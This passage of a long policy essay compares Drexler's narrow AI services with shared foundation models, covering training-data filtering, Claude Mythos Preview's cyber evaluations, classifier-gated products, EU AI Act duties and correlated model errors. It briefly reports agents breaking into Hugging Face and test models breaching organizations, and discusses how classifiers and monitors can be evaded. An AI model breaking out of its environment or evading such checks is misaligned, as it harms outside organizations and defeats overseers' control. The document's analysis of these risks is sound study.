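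A simpler weakness of the filtered models was that they could answer correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Drexler's condition covered use as well as training, so a filtered model with a search engine meets it in training but not in use. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defenses stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

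Filtering is also much less effective against bad behavior than against dangerous facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works better on technical knowledge because it is precise and comes from relatively few documents, while a tendency to be cruel or obliging requires no particular facts. By the same reasoning, filtering is a poor defense against emergent misalignment. Villains appear throughout fiction, history and the news, and a model trained without them would be a strange assistant and perhaps easy to deceive.

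These experiments used small models that had not learned to hold a conversation, and they tested knowledge mostly through short questions. They show that a developer can build a general model with a lasting gap in its knowledge. But the developer has to choose the gap before the expensive part of training begins, and every service built on the model will share it.

### Limits around the model

Drexler's description of adapted models as "flawed, but bounded" fits some of the five bounds much better than others. A company can decide how long a model runs, what input it receives, whether it retains earlier conversations and which other programs it can reach, whatever its weights contain. A developer can also set different limits on the same weights for different customers.

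Suppose a bank used the insecure-code model as a programming assistant. The bank could accept only programming requests, erase the model's memory after each job and give it no access to the internet. Nobody would then receive its advice on making a quick buck, but the assistant would still write flawed code, and the bank would install it. Restrictions on tools and memory do little to prevent harm from the output the bank permits. To catch the flaws, the bank needs a person or another system to check the code. Drexler recommended using other AI systems to criticize and monitor a service's results.

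The bank would also have to enforce its restrictions, which OpenAI failed to do with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

In the 2019 report, Drexler suggested monitoring which services a system calls on. A system that organizes food production can reasonably request help with cooking and delivery, but a request for help making nerve poisons should raise an alarm. However, when one general model contains knowledge of both cooking and nerve-poison chemistry, there may be no such request to observe.

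Drexler also noted that developers could heavily penalize the use of computation during training to remove unneeded abilities, even if computation was cheap. The insecure-code model was trained without such a penalty, and it kept its general abilities while its behavior changed across many of them. Drexler's 2019 argument had not distinguished a model's abilities from how it behaves when using them. He had expected a system trained for one task to be harmless at other tasks because it would be incompetent at them.

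Filtering could restore some of the separation he wanted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights and keep it in a database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. They found that filtered models can still use whatever they read, a weakness that would become useful here. The company could record each request to the database and refuse suspicious ones. This would work only while the company controlled the weights, since anyone who could download them could connect the model to their own database.

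## Claude Mythos Preview and capabilities found after training

Developers can restrict a model's dangerous abilities only if they know about them. Developers of the services Drexler described decide what a system is for, write down what it should do and check whether it does it, whereas developers of a general model train it first and then search for what it can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company chose not to offer it to the public.

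### Testing a specification and searching for abilities

Suppose testers try a translation service on n jobs, picked at random from the kind of work it will really do. If the service gets a share ε of all such jobs wrong, the chance that it passes every test is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If n tests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate ε is below about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure put it below roughly 0.1%. The calculation requires a definition of a good translation and a sample that resembles real use, and testers who have both can tell when they have tested enough.

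A general model's ability at a task depends on how people use it. Let s(θ, h) be the score of a model with weights θ when someone uses it in a particular way h, which includes the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation. The ability of interest is the best score that anyone could get:

C(θ) = max s(θ, h), over all h in H

where H contains every possible way of using the model. Testers try only a small part of H, so the best score they see is a lower bound on C. People keep discovering more of H, and the measured ability can therefore rise long after the weights stop changing.

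The bound holds only if the score is valid. A model that has memorized the answers from its training data will look better than it is, and enthusiastic users can also misjudge what they have seen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes early staff reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When colleagues followed up, they found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan.

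### Earlier surprises

GPT-2 had shown early signs of learning tasks from its prompt, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to test whether a larger model would do this better. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues reported that it did. The improvement was abrupt on simple sums. The full model answered two-digit additions almost perfectly, while a version less than a tenth of its size got only about half right.

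Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. If many abilities appear this way, a developer cannot know before training everything a larger model will be able to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the abruptness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. The score is then p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, although the model has improved gradually. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer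 came to the correct one, the curves were much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large set of benchmarks appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

This explains the shape of many curves, but it removes less of the surprise than "mirage" suggests. A nearly correct sum is of little use to someone who needs a correct one. And a smooth curve helps forecasters only if they already knew which ability to measure.

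Changing how a model is used can affect its performance as much as scaling it up. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised an OpenAI model's score on one test from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to its weights.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results on prompting, tools and other improvements that developers add after the main training. It estimated how much extra training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the original training computation.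 The estimates are rough, since a tool that helps with one task may do nothing for another. But a tester who omits an improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase is in effect measuring a model trained with a fifth of the computation.

### Whether Anthropic trained for hacking

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for cybersecurity skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic gives the same account in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of a program that lets selected organizations use the model for defense. *Claude Project Glasswing*, a shorter product page, adds that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find the software's flaws.

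Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that training taught security indirectly. Public code contains many fixes for security flaws, so a model that learns to program well will learn something about security even if no one plans it. The two skills are close together in Drexler's task-space, so the case is weak evidence against his claim that a system will lack abilities far from its task. It is better evidence that a developer may not know in advance how far an ability will extend.

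Anthropic had to revise its expectations quickly. A month before the announcement, its researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment, it had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

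Anthropic's older tests could no longer measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's abilities. The model solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public security benchmark, in all ten trials, and a perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked copies of the model to look for unreported flaws in real software. The model could not have read about such flaws in its training data, so it could not find them from memory.

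The search needed many attempts. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and uncovered a serious 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. If a model succeeds at something once in a thousand attempts on average, a tester has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a thousand.

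A test can also fail to reveal an ability the model already has. Anthropic gave several models a set of Firefox crashes and asked them to develop one into a working attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better after the testers removed the two most promising flaws. After reading a few records, the testers suspected that the model had recognized those two as the best candidates, spent its effort on them and failed. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly. Anthropic also found that its grading software had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong.

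### What the UK institute measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently and reported its first results in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. In "The Last Ones", the attacker takes over a company's network in 32 steps, from an initial survey to complete control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to carry out the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared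 with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

These results resemble the arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues discussed. Mythos Preview completed a little over a third more steps on average than Opus 4.6, and it finished the whole attack in three in ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a small gain in reliability can still greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. An organization defending its network has reason to care about both numbers, because the average gives some warning before the first completed attack.

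Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment. It got stuck in the parts involving ordinary office computing, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a different point in development. AISI published the new results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. The table shows how many of ten attempts each model finished.

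| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 3 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between three and six could be partly luck. The success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had finished it before. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without the release of a new model.

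*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research organization Epoch AI, distinguishes an early internal version from the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. AISI's first published results therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use. Developers can still easily freeze a system, as Drexler expected in his argument about testing, but testers need to know which version they have, and they can't tell from a shared product name.

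The mix-up also confused the public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Some sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well, which was true of the early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the version given to partners about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. So forecasters could have expected a model this capable before long, but probably not in April.

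AISI had difficulty measuring the newest models. It estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on the simulated networks, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

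None of this shows that the model could break into a well-defended company. AISI's simulated networks had no people or software actively defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Its results under these easy conditions therefore do not set a lower bound on how well it would do under harder ones.

### Old abilities that nobody had paid to find

Epoch AI was less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws than at exploiting them. 21 major organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder than before. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

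There is some evidence for this. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software project, had used other AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Sceptics can fairly argue from these results that the new model was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested. But the results also raise a concern about the older models, which developers had already released to the public. If those models could find many serious flaws, their release tests had not made this clear. This may be because nobody had paid for a large search.

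### One set of weights, several products

Anthropic at first controlled Mythos Preview mainly by choosing its users. It gave access to a limited group of organizations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to security work. Its software monitored their requests for misuse but did not block them, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was for approved partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that they have the same weights. In Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the system passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If g(c) is 1 when a classifier detects a restricted subject in the context c, and 0 otherwise,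 the product's output is

y = f(θ, c) when g(c) = 0

y = f(θ′, c) when g(c) = 1

where θ stands for the shared weights and θ′ for those of Opus 4.8.

The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, follow the same plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organizations, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. On 6 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals, with less blocking for those who qualify.

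OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra that September. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

These products look more like Drexler's services than the models inside them do. Fable 5 consists of a general model, a weaker model that can substitute for it, and classifiers with a narrow job. Drexler wanted developers to watch for suspicious requests between services, and the classifiers similarly watch for suspicious requests from customers. The classifiers' job can also be specified, so testers have something definite to check.

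Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, which suggests that the classifiers caught most of the relevant requests. Ordinary tests are weaker evidence of how well the classifiers catch disguised requests. The 3/n rule assumes randomly chosen inputs, but an attacker keeps trying until something works. If one disguise in 10,000 gets through, an attacker who tries 10,000 independent ones has about a 63% chance of succeeding. Anthropic also had its own staff and outside testers attack the classifiers, and concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

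The arrangement also depends on what the substitute can do. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. However, on a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so Opus 4.8 is clearly weaker than Mythos 5 but not incapable. The Opus 4.8 score is also a lower bound.

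Some requests have a purpose that no classifier can determine from the text alone. For example, a company that wants to repair its software and a criminal who wants to attack it may both ask for a list of its flaws. Anthropic therefore needs identity checks as part of its safety system.

### How much testing this restores

Anthropic's arrangement restores part of the thorough testing that Drexler expected. Testers can measure what the shared model can do without safeguards, then check separately whether each product blocks the dangerous abilities. Anthropic did both with the June models. A developer can also correct a product's limits without retraining the model. For example, within two days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed how it handled requests for help in building rival frontier models.

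But the specification covers only a few forbidden subjects. Outside them, Fable 5 is still meant for whatever its customers want, and nobody can randomly sample uses that people have yet to invent. Developers also build classifiers for dangers they already know about, so even classifiers that work well will miss an ability that nobody has searched for. Laws that require developers to evaluate their models can make the search more thorough, but they cannot supply a specification for the other uses.

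Anthropic acknowledged in April that it had found oversights late in its evaluation which might have led it to underestimate the model. It also wrote that its assessments increasingly relied on judgment, because many of the tests with clear scores had become too easy for the model. Releasing Mythos Preview to a small group first was a sensible response, because it gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic two months of outside experience before the public release of Fable 5. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them if users later discover more dangerous capabilities.

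Customers with a specific job are better placed to test the model. A law firm that uses Fable 5 to translate contracts can test it much as Drexler proposed, by checking the translations of a random sample of its contracts and counting the errors. The firm can estimate how often the translations are wrong without knowing whether the model can also hack into a bank.

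## The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the risks of a shared base

A law firm can check its own translations, but it can't see how the developer trained the underlying model or find out everything else the model can do. Thousands of other customers are in the same position. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products companies make with them. The rules for a model apply to its provider, usually the company that developed it.

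### The model and its uses

The Act's requirements for most AI products depend on their purpose. A program that ranks job applicants faces stricter rules than one that recommends films, whichever model runs inside it. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so lawmakers defined it by its abilities. It must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many other systems.

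Nobody can list every task such a model might perform, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training computation as a rough indicator of generality. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from a text description. This test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even if its training took ten times that much computation, nor does one that only plays chess or one that only forecasts the weather.

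BloombergGPT took 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it would exceed the computation threshold even though Bloomberg built it for a single industry. It would probably count as general-purpose, since about half its training text had nothing to do with finance. The translation networks that Drexler described in 2019 needed about a hundredth of the threshold. Large services of the specialized kind he expected can fall outside the law's general-purpose category, but only if their capabilities are narrow. A company that sells a general language model purely as a translator is still selling a general-purpose model.

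### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

A developer that publishes a model's weights under a genuinely free licence usually doesn't have to supply the documentation. This exemption matters for specialist models because many of the translation and medical models in earlier sections started from downloadable ones. A company that builds on an exempt model can inspect its weights but may learn little about how the developer trained or tested it.

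Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and assess and reduce "systemic risks". They must report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", so lawmakers had the shared base in mind.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for an exemption. Anthropic, for example, could not argue that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 take the underlying weights out of the class.

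The Commission acknowledges that training computation is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. It does not account for better prompts and tools, which can improve a model as much as several times more training would. But a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The guidelines also address the confusion over different versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run begins as part of that model's lifecycle. A newer checkpoint therefore counts as the same model, and the provider has to keep assessing it.

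A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

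### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

Making every hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's model a provider would burden thousands of organizations. Under the Commission's principle, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

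Many developers don't publish that figure. A company that can't find or estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 14 times the computation Bloomberg used to train its entire model, and would cost about $38 million at Bloomberg's cost per FLOP. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the cutoff. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the extra safety duties.

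The Commission reasons that a modification this large could change the risks in ways the original provider can't reasonably foresee. Small modifications can also do this. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples of insecure code to make GPT-4o give hostile answers to unrelated questions. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they trained on 305 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of the amount needed to meet the one-third rule's threshold for models of that size.

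So the indicator can miss the kind of change the principle is meant to catch. A much lower threshold would cover many harmless adaptations, which is a good reason for the Commission to avoid one, and computation would still be a poor guide to which adaptations are dangerous. A regulator would probably learn more from a short test of the model's behavior before and after fine-tuning.

When a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on OpenAI's computers, it can also be unclear which of the two made the modification. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who is responsible.

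### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office enforces them and can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

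The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he concludes that the office now expects providers to have prepared.

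On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

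The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts models that a developer is still using for research before putting them on the market. The main participant in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal OpenAI model. A Commission official told journalists that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the European market. Punto Informatico notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

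On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the companies had been reporting incidents. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She said requests for information are the usual first step and formal investigations could follow.

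Her remarks point to a weakness in regulating the base through its developer. A regulator that relies on a company's reports can learn only what the company has noticed and chosen to disclose. The AI Office also lets employees report problems anonymously and lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). These companies see how the model behaves in real use, though they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they can't easily replace.

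### The case for auditing the base

Barnett's 2023 argument about foundation models gives the main reason to concentrate on the base. He expected most important AI systems to be modified versions of a few models, so a problem in one of those models could spread throughout the economy. But the high cost of training a leading model also means there are few developers, which makes them easier for authorities to control. He thought this might roughly cancel the danger.

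A simple calculation shows how large the danger could be. Suppose five services each fail on 1% of occasions. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that the five use the same base model, which causes a tenth of each service's failures, and that a fault in the base affects all of them at once. The base then fails on 0.1% of occasions, so all five services fail together at least once in a thousand. More exactly, the chance for n services is

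b + (1 − b)rⁿ

where b is the chance that the base fails and r is the chance that a service fails for reasons of its own. Here b is 0.001 and r is about 0.009. The second term comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the base accounts for practically all of the joint risk.

Each service still fails 1% of the time, so a customer who tests only its own service will see no difference between the two cases, although joint failure is ten million times more likely in the second. Adding more services can't reduce the risk of joint failure below one in a thousand if they share a base, whereas each additional independent service makes it a hundred times less likely.

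If an audit leads the developer to remove half of the base's faults, the chance of joint failure also halves. A customer who runs one service on the base could remove every fault it introduced itself and leave that chance almost unchanged. Customers therefore lack the means to reduce the joint risk and have little incentive to try, which is a strong argument for making the developer do it.

A single repair can also reach many services. If a company discovers that a model misreads drug doses, the developer can correct it for every customer who uses the model through the developer's own computers. Customers who downloaded the weights have to install the new version themselves, and those who fine-tuned the old version have to fine-tune again. But a repair can also introduce a new fault into many services at once, so a careful developer tries it on a few customers first.

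The services may also share infrastructure as well as weights. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models were all severely disrupted for more than four hours. OpenAI traced the disruption to new monitoring software that had overloaded the systems managing its servers. The fault was not in the models, so an audit of their weights would not have revealed it. Copies of an open model running on other companies' computers would have kept working, even if they shared other flaws.

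If the Commission recalled a widely used model, every European service that depended on it would have to stop or switch to another model at the same time, much as in an outage. Regulators may be reluctant to cause such disruption, especially if hospitals or banks rely on the model. They could reduce it by requiring important services to have a replacement ready.

### What an audit of the base leaves out

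In the example, the base caused only a tenth of each service's failures. Even a perfect audit of the base would leave the other nine tenths, which came from the services' own instructions, software and data. The figure is invented, but real services can fail in many ways that an auditor of the base never sees.

In the earlier notation, an auditor examines f(θ, c) for the original weights θ and a sample of contexts c. A bank that turns the model into a loan adviser adds its own prompt and connects the model to customer records. The bank may also fine-tune the model, which replaces θ with θ + Δ. The auditor can't test the adviser before it exists, and the bank may change it every month.

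Tools widen the gap. A model that gives sound answers in conversation might behave differently when it can run programs for several days and exchange messages with other agents. After OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and failed to isolate them, they turned to Hugging Face. An auditor who questioned a single copy of the model would have had little chance of predicting this. Auditors can give a model tools and long tasks, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, but they have to guess how customers will set it up.

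The EU meant to fill much of this gap with its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Lawmakers have since postponed most of those rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Dividing the work between the two sets of rules is sensible, but for more than a year the Commission can enforce detailed duties on the base while some of the law's main safeguards for the riskiest uses have yet to take effect.

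A good audit of the base model can also make customers careless. If the model has passed an official evaluation, a company building on it may assume that its own product is safe without checking the product itself. The information that providers must give these companies is supposed to prevent this, but its value will depend on how plainly providers describe what they did not test.

### Whether shared parts fail the same people

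The calculation assumed that a fault in the base affects every service. Bommasani and Creel, with three colleagues, tested something close to this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They were concerned about the same person getting a bad result from every system, which they called outcome homogenization. If one employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but this does not help if every employer's software makes the same mistake.

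They measured it by comparing how often all the systems fail the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

H = P(all fail) / [P(first fails) × P(second fails) × …]

A value of 1 means the failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. In the five-service example, H would be about ten million.

The researchers first looked at shared training data. They trained simple models on German credit records and US census data to make two or three different predictions about each person, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from a different random sample of the same population. Sharing the records generally made the models more likely to make wrong predictions about the same people, although there were exceptions. Average error rates were nearly identical in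 both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups. An auditor who compares only the average error rates of groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. In one experiment, the researchers built systems to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Systems built on CLIP, a shared image model, failed on the same people less often than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the systems built on it from learning the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, which the systems trained from scratch all picked up.

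This suggests that separate training does not guarantee independence. The systems trained from scratch shared no starting weights, but they had learned from the same small set of pictures. A broad shared base can apparently give more varied results than several narrow systems trained on the same data.

How the base was adapted also mattered. Leaving CLIP unchanged and training only a small final layer for each task produced more overlapping failures than fine-tuning the whole model, and the researchers found the same pattern in a language model. Prompting also leaves the base unchanged, so prompted services might fail together more often than fine-tuned ones. However, the experiments did not test prompting, and the models were far smaller than current ones.

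### Similar mistakes from separate developers

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so using a mix of them only partly reduces the risk that systems built on a shared base will fail together. Drexler's safety proposals relied heavily on this kind of diversity among models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

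Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. On the Stanford leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. Common origins mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where having the same architecture was associated with nearly 8 points more agreement. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

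A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This was surprising because Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The case suggests that customers can't always tell from public information how similar two models are.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so these percentages do not give the probability that two models will fail together. Two models might rarely fail on the same question but still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two students who had never met might choose the same one.

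*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) provides some direct evidence of joint failure. It reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. Independent errors would probably not have produced any such questions, even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time. Some of the 160 may have been exceptionally hard or had a mistake in the answer key, and the models are now old.

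*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote among them was less accurate than the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but the errors were clearly far from independent. Fifteen independent models that were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

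Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often especially large for models from the grader's own company. Having AI systems criticize one another, as Drexler suggests, can still catch many errors, but this check is less reliable than it appears when the systems have learned from much the same text.

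Using different models still helps. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. When every employer used the same model, three quarters of applicants got no interviews. When 20 employers each chose a model at random, that share fell to about 20%. With independent random rankings, it would be 0.3%. Part of the gap between 20% and 0.3% is reasonable, since some applicants are poorly suited to the job and good models should agree about them.

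To include this partial independence in the earlier example, suppose the five services are divided between two base models, each of which fails on 0.1% of occasions. If the two fail independently, all five services fail together about once in a million occasions. But if one base also fails on 30% of the occasions when the other does, all five fail together about three times in ten thousand. The second base then reduces the risk by about 70%, which is useful but far less than the thousandfold reduction that independence would bring.

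Separate development therefore provides less safety than Drexler's 2019 report assumed, and the move to shared models has reduced safety less than a comparison with truly independent services would suggest. A shared base still has dangers that separately trained models avoid, such as a single faulty update that reaches everyone. The number of suppliers is a poor measure of how much models differ in their errors of knowledge and judgment. A hospital that wants a second model to check its first should run both on its own past cases and see how often they are wrong about the same patient.

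## DeepSeek-R1's small models and what distillation keeps

Models from different companies may make similar mistakes partly because some have learned from others' answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some web pages in the training data for R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had not added them on purpose.

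Developers also do this deliberately through distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) answers many prompts and a smaller one (the student) learns to give similar answers. The student costs less to run, so distillation should suit anyone who wants a cheap, specialized service of the kind Drexler described in 2019, but someone has to build the general teacher first.

### How a student learns from a teacher

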